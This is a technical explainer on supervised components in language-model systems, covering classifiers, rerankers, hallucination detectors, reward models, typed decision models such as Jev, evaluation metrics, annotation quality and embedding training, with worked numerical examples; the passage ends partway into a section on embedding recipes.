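# Supervised learning inside language-model systems: embeddings, rerankers, reward models and output classifiers

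## What supervised components do in a language-model system

Companies seldom deploy a language model by itself. They surround it with other models, usually smaller, that each do one narrow task, such as finding documents for the language model to draw on or checking its finished answer for invented facts. Another model may have scored the language model's answers during training, months earlier. These are supervised components, models that learned from labelled examples to score or classify text inside a larger system. Like the spam filters engineers have built for decades, each returns a score that ordinary software can compare with another number and act on.

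### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning begins with a training set, which pairs each input with its correct output, called the label. For a spam filter, the inputs are emails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are close to the labels, in the hope that the model will also do well on emails nobody has marked.

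Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, work through a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They describe one short review with six numbers: 3 positive words, 2 negative words, a 1 because the word "no" occurs, 3 pronouns such as "I" and "you", a 0 for the absence of exclamation marks, and 4.19, the logarithm of the review's length. Each number has a weight. A positive word adds 2.5 to the total, for instance, and a negative word takes away 5. The weighted numbers plus a constant of 0.1 come to 0.833. A total like this can be any number at all, so the logistic function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

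$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A total of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive totals approach 1, and 0.833 becomes 0.70. The classifier's estimate is a 70% chance that the review is positive. (Whether such estimates match how often reviews really turn out positive is the question of calibration.)

How good an estimate that was depends on the label. A loss function turns the mismatch into a single number, and for classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy. With *y* for the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and *p* for the model's probability of a positive review, it is

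$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36, if the review was positive, and −ln 0.30, or 1.2, if it was negative. Confident mistakes give a much larger loss. If the model gives a negative review a 0.99 probability of being positive, the loss is 4.6.

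Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Jurafsky and Martin show one such step on a simplified classifier whose only features are a review's counts of positive and negative words, here 3 and 2. All weights start at zero, so the probability is 0.5, and the label is 1. The slope of the loss for each weight is (*p* − *y*) times the input, which gives −1.5 for positive words, −1.0 for negative words and −0.5 for the constant. Subtracting a tenth of each slope from its weight gives new weights of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which raise the review's probability to 0.67. The step also wrongly makes negative words count slightly in a review's favour, and it takes many negative reviews to push that weight below zero.

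A model with enough weights can memorise its training set, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will do well on new inputs. Developers therefore hold back two other sets of labelled examples. They use a development set to compare versions and choose settings, then run the best version on a test set that played no part in those choices. Only the test result is good evidence of how the model will perform on new inputs.

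The film example is classification, where the output is one of a fixed set of categories. With more than two categories, the softmax function replaces the logistic function and turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Regression predicts a quantity, such as the number of minutes a support request will take, and its loss measures the distance between the predicted number and the true one. In ranking, only the order matters. Given a query and two passages, scores of 8.1 and 7.9 are as good as 0.6 and 0.2, as long as the better passage gets the higher score. A ranking score therefore need not be a probability, and a cut-off that works with one ranking model may not work with another.

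### Turning a language model into a classifier

Current components start from a language model pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text, because counting positive words misses most of what a sentence means. The model splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The layers produce a vector for each token, a list of numbers that reflects the token and the text around it.

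These models come in two main designs. An encoder computes each token's vector using the words before and after it, and is pretrained to fill in masked words. A decoder uses only what came before, and is pretrained to predict the next token. Chatbots are decoders. Encoders tend to be small. BERT, the best-known encoder, has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and about 100 million weights, while the large decoder Llama 3 has 405 billion weights (Jurafsky and Martin 2026, *Masked Language Models*).

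To make a classifier, developers add a small output layer to a pretrained model. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) trained a BERT classifier to detect AI-written text in Turkish news. The classifier's output layer has 2 × 768 weights plus two constants, which adds 1,538 numbers to the millions already in the model. The layer computes the same weighted sum as for the film reviews, with 768 learned features instead of six hand-picked ones. Training then adjusts the whole model, including the pretrained part.

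The output layer needs one vector that represents the whole text. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong* (2026) uses the first token's vector for an encoder and the last token's for a decoder. In a decoder, only the last token's vector is computed from the entire text. Reward models usually use the last token's vector too. Roitman (2026) explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that developers replace a language model's next-token prediction layer with one that turns this vector into a single number.

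Whether an encoder or a decoder makes the better classifier depends partly on which models exist. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared matched pairs of the two and found that encoders were stronger at classification and retrieval, while decoders were stronger at generation. Further pretraining on the other design's task did not close the gap. Yet the leading models on a public embedding leaderboard at the time were built from decoders and had seven billion weights or more, because nobody had built encoders of that size.

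Instead of using an output layer, a system can prompt a large language model to write its verdict in words. This is slower because a generating model produces one token per pass, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes, while a classifier needs only one. Roitman puts the time at 10–70 milliseconds for a classifier and half a second to five seconds for a generating model, though these are rough figures that vary with model size and hardware. The classifier also returns a number directly, whereas a written verdict has to be parsed.

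The distinction between classifiers and text generators is not sharp. *Koa-decision* (2026) keeps a decoder's ordinary text output but trains the decoder to give its decision as a single token from a fixed set of labels. Vendors also sell general decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. Adding an output layer requires access to the model's internal vectors, so *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) could add one only to models with public weights.

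### One question through a support assistant

A company that sells accounting software by subscription might have a few thousand passages of help text. A customer writes, "I bought the annual plan three weeks ago and cancelled today. Do I get my money back?" One passage grants a full refund on annual plans cancelled within 30 days of purchase, which answers the customer's question. Another passage uses almost the same words, but it covers monthly plans and excludes refunds.

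A language model alone would have to guess the answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that its training data lacks a company's internal documents and stops at a fixed date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by searching for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt. The table shows how such a system handles the question, step by step, and its last row covers a model used earlier, during training.

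| Component | Takes in | Returns | What the system decides from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage retriever | The question and the stored passages | 50 candidates, each with a score | Which passages stay in play |
| Reranker | The question with one candidate, 50 times over | A relevance score for each pair | Which five passages enter the prompt |
| Generating model | The question and five passages | A written answer | What the draft reply says |
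| Hallucination detector | The draft and the five passages | A score for each sentence | Whether to keep a sentence, cut it or call in a person |
| Safety classifier | The question and the draft | A score for each kind of harm | Whether to send the reply or block it |
| Reward model (training only) | A prompt and one possible answer | One score for quality | Which answers to favour |

The retriever has to be fast because it searches every passage. It can match keywords, which involves no learning, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. An embedding model gives related texts similar lists, so a question that says "money back" can match a passage that says "refund". The company computes the passages' embeddings in advance, so only the question needs processing while the customer waits.

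Both refund passages will probably be among the 50 candidates. The reranker has a better chance of separating them because it is usually a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and passage together. It can therefore relate "annual" in one to "monthly" in the other. Each candidate requires its own pass through the network, so the reranker is run on 50 passages rather than thousands.

Suppose the generating model now writes: "Yes. You cancelled within 30 days, so you will receive a full refund. The money will arrive within five working days." No passage mentions five working days. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that retrieved text reduces invented content but does not eliminate it, and that the invented parts read like the rest. The detector might give the last sentence a score of 0.92. If the company's software acts on any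 score at or above a threshold of 0.5, it cuts the sentence. The paper also notes that cutting is safe but loses information, and that flagging a sentence does not correct it.

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the system. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim that the retrieved articles did not support. Simpler RAG set-ups hallucinated in 4.8% to 6.2% of simulated cases, and the full system in fewer than 0.1%. A language model identified the hallucinations, so some caution is needed with the smallest figure. The paper credits the improvement to constraints that tie the answer to retrieved articles, so a separate detector is not the only remedy.

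The safety classifier might score a refund question and a polite reply at 0.01 for toxic or dangerous content, far below any sensible threshold, so the system sends the answer.

The reward model, which plays no part in the process described above, learned from people's preferences between answers. Its scores helped improve the generating model, called the policy in this role. There are two main ways to use those scores.

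In best-of-N, the system samples N answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The policy's weights stay the same and every reply requires N generations, so Wang, Wang and Nie (2025), in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, classify it as a method that uses extra computation after training.

In reinforcement learning from a reward, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The added computation happens during training, and afterwards the policy can answer in one attempt without the reward model.

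Rewards can be designed for a specific job. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a customer-support agent on 4,270 past conversations. It assigned rewards at the level of individual claims, using the human operators' replies as references.

### Measuring whether a component works

Suppose the company has people check 1,000 of the assistant's answers, and they find an unsupported statement in 50. The hallucination detector flags 60 answers, 40 correctly and 20 as false alarms. It misses the other 10 faulty answers.

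| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that are faulty | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| Recall | Share of faulty answers that the detector flags | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | Share of sound answers that the detector flags | 20/950 = 0.02 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 |

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't get a good F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy is a much weaker check, because a detector can score well on it without flagging anything. This detector classifies 970 of 1,000 answers correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly. Jurafsky and Martin give the extreme example of looking for 100 relevant tweets in a million, where a classifier that finds none of them is 99.99% accurate.

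Precision also depends on how common the fault is. If only 5 answers in 1,000 were faulty, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 4 correct flags and about 21 false alarms, and precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.16. Precision on a test set where half the answers are faulty is therefore a poor guide to precision in a live system where faults are rare.

Unlike all of these numbers, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. For example, if two faulty answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the faulty answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is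 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not account for how rare faults are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare.

Measures of search results need to account for position. Recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first *k* results. Suppose the refund rule and a page on how to request a refund are the only passages relevant to the customer's question. If the retriever ranks them 3rd and 14th, recall@10 is 0.5 and recall@20 is 1.

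Recall@10 is the same whether a passage comes 1st or 10th. The measure nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more credit for higher places. It starts from

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where *rel* is 1 for a relevant passage at position *i* and 0 otherwise, or a grade if the labels have several levels. It then divides by the value for the best possible order. The passage in 3rd place contributes 1/log₂4, or 0.5, and the one in 14th contributes nothing. The best order would put the two passages 1st and 2nd, for 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG@10 is 0.5/1.63, or 0.31. If the reranker then moves them to 1st and 4th place, it rises to 0.88.

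Recall@k suits the retriever, because a reranker can repair a bad order but cannot recover a passage the retriever missed. A system can be much better at finding the right passage than at ranking it first. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer-service assistant that combines keyword and embedding search, reranks the results with a cross-encoder, and then has a language model choose between answering, asking for clarification and handing over to a person. In a test on 309 past queries, the right help entry was among the first 50 results for 96.76% of them, but the reranker put it first for only 56.31%. Replacing the language model, Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-4o changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one percentage point. *RAGAL* (2026), on a technical-support assistant at a government agency, reports that further training of the retriever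 raised recall@10 by 19 points; the assistant's developers left upgrading the generating model until last.

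## Deciding whether to train a component, and getting its labels

A support assistant depends on many small decisions about text, such as whether the customer is asking for a refund, which team should take the ticket, and how annoyed the customer is on a four-point scale. A company can train a classifier for each decision, which is usually the most accurate choice when it has enough labels. Other methods need no training examples, only a smaller labelled set for testing.

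### Five ways to get a decision

A company with labels can fine-tune a small pretrained encoder or train a probe, a small classifier whose input is the activations that a language model computes while processing the text. A probe adds almost no computation if the language model is running anyway, but the company needs access to the activations and has to retrain the probe whenever the language model changes.

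A company without training labels can describe the task to a language model and parse the written reply. It can also number the options in the prompt and look up the probability of each number, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. If "1", "2" and "3" get 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, dividing each by their sum of 0.80 gives option probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. A decision model returns the same kind of output through an interface built for the purpose.

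*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) timed most of these methods and is the source of the delays and costs in the table.

| Method | Labels needed | Delay per request, cost per 1,000 decisions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Training and test sets | About 0.06 s | The company owns the model, but a new category means new labels and retraining |
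| Probe | Training and test sets | Almost nothing extra | Tied to one language model with accessible activations |
| Language model, written reply | Test set | 8 to 28 s, $0.03 to $0.07 | A new prompt changes the task, but software has to parse the reply |
| Language model, option probabilities | Test set | 0.4 to 1 s, $0.01 to $0.06 | Requires access to token probabilities |
| Decision model (Jev) | Test set | 0.14 s, $0.008 | New options need no training, but the vendor can change the model |

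The longest delays come from a slow case, in which each request carried five questions and the language models wrote a separate reply to each. Running costs rarely determine the choice, because a million short decisions cost between $8 and about $70 at these prices. If a label costs 10 cents, 5,000 training labels cost $500, so labels are the larger expense in most systems.

### What a decision model does

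TypeSafe AI, a start-up, opened early access to Jev in mid-September 2026 and called it the first "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. A request to Jev consists of a state, which is text or structured data, and one or more typed questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three question types. For a Choice question, Jev picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each. For a Noul question, it judges whether a statement is true and returns one number between 0 and 1. For a Score question, it places the state on a scale of ordered levels. When a request contains several questions, Jev answers each in isolation.

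Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) describes a request about a customer whose payouts kept failing and who had to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 to the billing team, 0.89 to the customer needing a reply that day, and 0.07 to a refund request. On a four-level annoyance scale from "Calm" (0) to "Angry" (3), it gave "Frustrated" (2) a probability of 0.66. The expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities, was 2.34. Almost all of the remaining 0.34 must have gone to "Angry", since 2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34.

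Ordinary code then acts on the numbers. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a refund workflow in which Jev estimates only whether the customer is asking for a refund, while code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. TypeSafe AI recommends dividing the work this way, by asking one narrow question at a time and combining the answers in code. A Noul question about whether a passage answers a query would turn the same model into a reranker.

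TypeSafe has disclosed mostly how to use Jev and what it costs. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the launch post by TypeSafe's founder, gives a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with output free, and response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, both of which outsiders can check. TypeSafe also claims in the post that Jev is about as intelligent as existing language models on quick judgements, that it is 40 to 200 times faster at that level, that its probabilities are calibrated, and that it "can't" hallucinate. The last claim is true only in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return an option that is not on the list. It can still choose the wrong option with high confidence.

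The post names a training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, without explaining it. According to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or training reward. TypeSafe also reports no results on public benchmarks. Its evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two leading language models, so they measure agreement with those models, not correctness.

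Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the launch. Of the 27 that tested a model, only five compared it with the option probabilities of an ordinary language model. Those five did not show that the typed interface itself improved accuracy. Jev's clear gains were in speed and cost. Several papers reported that it matched stronger models, but often on tests where nearly every model scored close to 100%.

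Competitors followed within weeks, including a decision model from Microsoft and several open ones (毕, 2026, *Jev上新，会看图做决策了*). In October, TypeSafe AI announced version 1.14 of *Jev*, with experimental image input, longer context and a new question type, Box, which locates an object in an image. The company does not vouch for these features in production. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tested the new version on 45 image datasets. Jev answered 80.5% of Choice questions correctly, compared with 76.2% for the better of two general models. On Box questions, Jev scored 73.9%, compared with 87.3% for the better of the two.

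Developers adopted Jev quickly. *Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026) found 2,170 public GitHub projects that used Jev by 22 September, 1,865 of them created in the week after the launch. The most common purpose was judging an attribute of some text (77% of projects), followed by scoring or ranking (52%) and choosing an action (31%). Choice appeared in 81% of projects, Noul in 72% and Score in 45%. The counts don't measure whether these early projects worked, and they exclude private and commercial use.

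### Trained and untrained models on the same questions

Rafe and Das ran the broadest comparison of decision models with the alternatives. They tested eight decision-model checkpoints from six families (Jev 1.13 and seven open ones). They compared these with four generative language models with 14 to 31 billion weights, classifiers trained on each task, and a zero-shot classifier. The zero-shot classifier was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and here it was applied to the input and a description of each option.

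One benchmark has 2,000 questions about workflows such as customer service and invoice processing. The task in CLINC-150 is to identify which of 150 intents a user's request expresses, and Banking77 is the same task with 77 banking intents. In GoEmotions, the task is to identify which of six emotions a Reddit comment expresses. Four more tasks come from social science. Rafe and Das gave the options neutral names such as "o1" and put all the meaning in the descriptions, so that the names wouldn't influence the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

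| Model | Trained on the task's labels | Workflows | CLINC-150 | Banking77 | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 75.6 |
| Regression on embeddings | Yes | 70.2 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B, written reply | No | 74.1 | 94.2 | 82.1 | 57.3 |
| Jev 1.13 | None known | 73.2 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 60.4 |
| Kev-9B, an open decision model | Banking77 only | 71.2 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 60.8 |
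| Zero-shot classifier | No | 41.1 | 50.7 | 68.3 | 49.0 |

DeBERTa, an encoder with under half a billion weights, came first on all four benchmarks when fine-tuned on labeled examples. Even a logistic regression on ready-made embeddings beat Jev by more than 11 points on Banking77, and it trains in minutes on an ordinary computer. These classifiers had plenty of labels. The CLINC-150 training set, for example, has 100 examples for each intent, or 15,000 in all.

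Training on labels did not help with two of the social-science tasks, predicting whether an online discussion will end in a personal attack and judging whether a participant holds a position of power. Both are yes/no questions, so guessing gives about 50%. The fine-tuned DeBERTa reached only 59% on each, about the same as Jev. The text probably does not contain enough information to determine the answer, and training cannot add it.

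Without labels, no decision model was significantly more accurate than Jev on workflows or CLINC-150. Gemma matched Jev on workflows and beat it by 2.8 points on CLINC-150, while the smaller Qwen3-14B was significantly worse than Jev on both. The open decision models varied even more. Two checkpoints of one of them, Laya, scored about 36% on workflows, below the 47% from always giving each question's most common answer. A model's type therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy, and only a test on the company's own examples can show which model to choose.

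Asking models for written replies caused additional errors. Qwen3.6-27B scored 68.3% on CLINC-150 because it often wrote an option's description after its name, which the parser rejected. When Rafe and Das accepted such answers, its score rose to 90.7%. Mistral-Small-24B gave unreadable replies to 77% of the questions on one emotion task. Reading the probabilities that the model assigns to each option avoids this problem.

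Adding options made most models gradually less accurate. On the same 600 requests, Jev's accuracy fell from 99.0% with 5 options to 91.3% with 150, and Kev-9B's fell from 98.0% to 85.0%. The English version of Laya fell from 85.2% with 20 options to 2.0% with 50, because the descriptions of 50 options took 302 tokens and Laya had room for only 192. It cut every description, which left only meaningless names. Jev's accuracy also fell, to 67.3%, when it chose the general domain first and then the intent within it, because it chose the right domain only 70.3% of the time.

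Rafe and Das also swapped the option names in yes/no questions while keeping the descriptions in place. In a refund question, for example, the option called "yes" would carry the description "the customer is not asking for a refund". A model that relied on the descriptions would choose the same description as before. Jev chose a different one on 50.5% of workflow questions, compared with 1.3% when Rafe and Das repeated a request unchanged. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.31, which is worse than guessing, so it was largely following the names. Four open decision models changed their choice on 4% to 7% of questions, and the generative models on 17% to 49%. When the names were digits or random letters, Jev's choices were nearly as stable as on repeated requests.

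An ordinary language model can do much of this work without extra training, even at a modest size. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, read option probabilities from an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. They number the options and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens that complete each number. Closing every number with a bracket keeps option 1 distinct from option 12. The softmax function then turns the totals *s*ₖ into probabilities:

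$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The unmodified model answered 81.4% of 231 public test questions for decision models correctly. Fine-tuning all its weights lowered this to 80.1%, while training a small set of added weights raised it to 84.0%, a gain of only six questions. Training helped far more when the task was specialised and the model was small. On Banking77, training raised the four-billion-weight model from 69.0% to 75.2% and a 0.6-billion-weight model from 22.2% to 60.5%.

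Training on intent questions alone made the larger model say "yes" too often, and its score on the 231 questions fell to 74.9%. When Li and Wagle instead let the untrained model write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before answering, it scored 94.8%, level with the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning at that length loses most of the speed advantage, so it suits hard decisions that don't need a fast answer.

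Based on their results, Rafe and Das recommend fine-tuning a classifier if the options are stable and labels exist. If there are no labels, or the options change faster than the company can retrain, they recommend using a decision model or the probabilities a language model assigns to the options, after checking the chosen method on a labelled sample of the system's own traffic. They also recommend giving options neutral names and putting the meaning in descriptions that fit the model's input limit. Finally, they advise setting thresholds separately for each model and task, and readjusting the probabilities whenever the task or the number of options changes.

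Their rules also cover requests that fit none of the options. Jev still sent 31% of out-of-scope requests to some handler when its threshold kept the error rate on ordinary requests near 5%. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option cut this to 19.5%. Some open models almost never chose such an option, so the option needs testing too.

A cascade can combine a trained model with an untrained one. On CLINC-150, a small open model trained on that benchmark handled the requests it was confident about and passed the other 25% to Jev. The pair matched Jev's accuracy at 43% of its cost. The gain depends on the second model being better on the cases the first passes to it, which the company has to measure for each pair.

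### Where labels come from

Labels usually come from people, who read examples and apply written instructions. Those instructions have to cover awkward cases. For example, if a customer asks for a refund and also threatens to cancel, annotators need a rule for whether the ticket goes to billing or to retention. Without one, each annotator will invent their own. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, especially when the task requires an expert.

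Users provide plentiful free labels when they click on search results, reopen tickets or mark answers as helpful. But these actions depend only partly on whether the system was right. People click on a result partly because it is at the top, and a customer who believes a confident wrong answer will not reopen the ticket. Users also cannot click on passages the system never showed them, so treating unclicked passages as irrelevant creates false negatives.

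One of Rafe and Das's social-science tasks shows how misleading such labels can be. The task is to identify the emotion in a social media post, with the post's hashtag taken as the correct answer. The fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 93.8% and Jev 50.4%, a gap of 43 points. The gap was only 15 points on GoEmotions, which has the same task but uses labels that several human raters agreed on. The datasets differ in other ways, but the results of another model, decider-2b, also suggest that the hashtag labels widened the gap. Decider-2b had trained on the hashtag dataset and scored 80.3% there, but only matched Jev on GoEmotions. Much of what it had learned was how the hashtag dataset assigns labels, and little of that helped it recognise emotions elsewhere.

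The third source is a larger model, which can label thousands of examples for a few dollars. The accuracy of its labels varies widely by task. If Gemma-4-31B were the annotator, about 6% of its labels would differ from the reference labels on CLINC-150 and about 43% on GoEmotions.

A model can also label the same input inconsistently. The reference answers in Rafe and Das's workflow benchmark come from a model with about four billion weights, sampled three times per question. A single sample from that model agreed with a reference built from its other samples only 73.5% of the time. The fine-tuned DeBERTa reached 79.3% on this benchmark because it learned the labelling model's typical answer, which a single sample often differs from. Both numbers measure agreement with the labelling model's answers, which may be wrong.

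Having a second model check the labels is weaker protection than it seems, because two models can agree and both be wrong. Ling and colleagues used one AI agent to classify the 2,170 projects and a second agent, running the same model, to review the main labels. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment on grading answers against a rubric, in which other language models judged the cases that Jev had got wrong with the most confidence. Those models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time. These were the hardest errors to catch, so the overlap is smaller on ordinary ones.

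A sensible approach is therefore to use model-written labels for a large training set, where some errors are tolerable, and have people label the few hundred examples in the test set. Li and Wagle were stricter and trained only on public datasets that people had annotated.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

Before trusting a set of human labels, a company should have two people label the same sample independently. The share of examples on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two annotators check the same 100 answers for invented facts, and each flags 10, with only 5 in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 90%, even though each confirmed only half of the other's flags.

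Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators flagged answers at random at their own rates. Both would flag the same answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha also handles more than two annotators and missing labels. Weighted versions for ordered scales treat a disagreement between "Frustrated" and "Angry" as smaller than one between "Calm" and "Angry".

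A low kappa is a reason to read the disagreements before buying more labels. If they cluster around one kind of example, the instructions probably need another rule. If they are scattered, the annotators may be careless or the question may have no clear answer. Kappa can also compare a model's labels with a person's, and the agreement between two people is a standard for judging the result.

### Keeping the test set separate

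Randomly splitting examples into training and test sets often puts near-copies in both, because customers send the same complaint twice, tickets include text from earlier ones, and many messages come from one template. This leakage lets the model score well by memorizing training examples. Suppose a model gets 80% of new examples right and all near-copies right. If near-copies make up a tenth of the test set, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 10%, or 82%. If they make up half, it is 90%.

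The safest remedy is to split by group, keeping everything from one customer, conversation or source document on the same side. If inputs change over time, training on older examples and testing on newer ones also comes closer to real use. Software can then search for remaining near-copies by comparing text with case and punctuation removed, runs of characters or words, and embeddings. Rafe and Das checked the 800 CLINC-150 requests in their test against the benchmark's training set. None matched exactly, but 5 matched when they ignored case and punctuation, and 20 were near-duplicates by character overlap.

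The filter has to suit the length of the texts. Li and Wagle removed any training example that shared either 13 consecutive words or an identical sentence of six or more words with a test example. The 13-word rule alone would miss exact copies of many customer messages, because they are shorter than 13 words.

Removing test examples that also appear in the training data does not undo the effect of training on the same source. On the hashtag task, decider-2b kept its 80.3% accuracy on the 468 test posts that were absent from its training data. Outsiders cannot check the training data of hosted models such as Jev, so a recent, private sample of the deploying company's own traffic is a better test than any public benchmark.

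### What wrong labels do to a measured score

Test labels contain errors too, and these distort the results. Take a yes/no task on which a model's true accuracy is *a*, and suppose that a fraction *e* of the test labels are flipped at random. The model appears correct in two cases: when it is right and the label is intact, and when it is wrong and the label is flipped to match. Measured accuracy is therefore

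$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 20% of labels are flipped, a model with 90% true accuracy has a measured accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and even a perfect model would reach only 0.80. If the company knows the fraction of flipped labels, *e*, perhaps from an expert's review of a sample, it can calculate the true accuracy, *a*, from the measured accuracy, *m*, using *a* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). Here that gives (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.90. With many options, the 0.1 × 0.2 term nearly disappears, because a wrong label rarely matches a wrong answer.

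Random flips also shrink the difference between models by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. At *e* = 0.2, models with true accuracies of 90% and 85% would measure 74% and 71%. The better model still scores higher on average, but detecting the smaller difference takes nearly three times as many test examples. Test sets are often too small even with perfect labels. At 90% accuracy, 400 perfectly labeled examples leave a margin of error of about three points either way.

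Label errors distort test results most when the fault is rare. Of the 1,000 assistant answers in the earlier example, 50 contained an unsupported statement. If 2% of the labels are flipped, 1 faulty answer gets the label "sound" and 19 sound answers get the label "faulty". The test set then records 68 faults, of which 49 are real. A perfect detector would flag only those 49 of the 68, so its measured recall would be 72%, although its measured accuracy would still be 98%.

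Systematic labeling errors are more dangerous because they can make a bad model look good. Suppose the labeling instructions send every message containing "cancel" to the retention team, and this is wrong for 200 of 1,000 tickets because the customer only wants a refund. A model that routes all 1,000 correctly would score 80% against these labels, while a model that learned the faulty rule would score 100%, though its true accuracy is 80%. Random errors follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model can't raise its score by copying them.

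More labels from the same source do not help, since they contain the same error. The company needs a sample that someone has labelled independently, preferably an expert working from the original documents. Tang and Zheng describe such a check on Jev's labelling of police crash reports. Across 2,416 human judgments, the features being labelled were present 2.7% of the time, while Jev's probabilities implied 4.8%. Adjusting the probabilities using some of the human labels reduced calibration error on the rest by a factor of 3.3.

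## Training an embedding model for search

A reranker cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed, so a search system depends heavily on its embedding model. Developers train the model on questions with right and wrong passages until the vectors of the right passages are closest to the question's vector. Right passages are fairly easy to collect, but wrong ones are harder to choose, because an obviously wrong passage teaches the model little and a right passage mislabelled as wrong teaches it the opposite of what it should learn.

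### Separate vectors for questions and passages

Embedding models for search are usually bi-encoders, which encode the question and the passage separately. A search system can therefore compute the passage vectors once and store them in an index, whereas a cross-encoder would have to process every passage again for each question. The drawback is that a passage's vector cannot depend on the question, so the same vector has to serve every question about that passage. Moreira, Ak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* that a single vector often loses fine detail such as exact wording.

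The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The similarity score lies between −1 and 1. For a question at (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a passage at (1, 0) scores 0.60. All three vectors have length 1. Most models scale their output to this length so that a search only has to multiply and add.

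A vector of 1,024 numbers takes 4 kilobytes at four bytes per number. The index for 5,000 passages is therefore about 20 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can compare a question with all of them in milliseconds. Ten million passages take 41 gigabytes, and most systems use approximate search at that size. One kind of index groups nearby vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters closest to the question. Another links each vector to its neighbours and follows the links towards the question. Both sometimes miss a close passage, so a company should compare the results with those of an exact search on a sample of questions.

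Shorter vectors save space too. In Matryoshka training, developers apply the loss to the first few hundred numbers of each vector as well as to the whole vector, so the company can later shorten the vectors with little drop in accuracy.

### A current recipe, stage by stage

Two families of embedding models have well-documented training recipes. *Giga-Embeddings* (Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues, 2026) describes three models for Russian, English and other languages. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three from Alibaba, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights.

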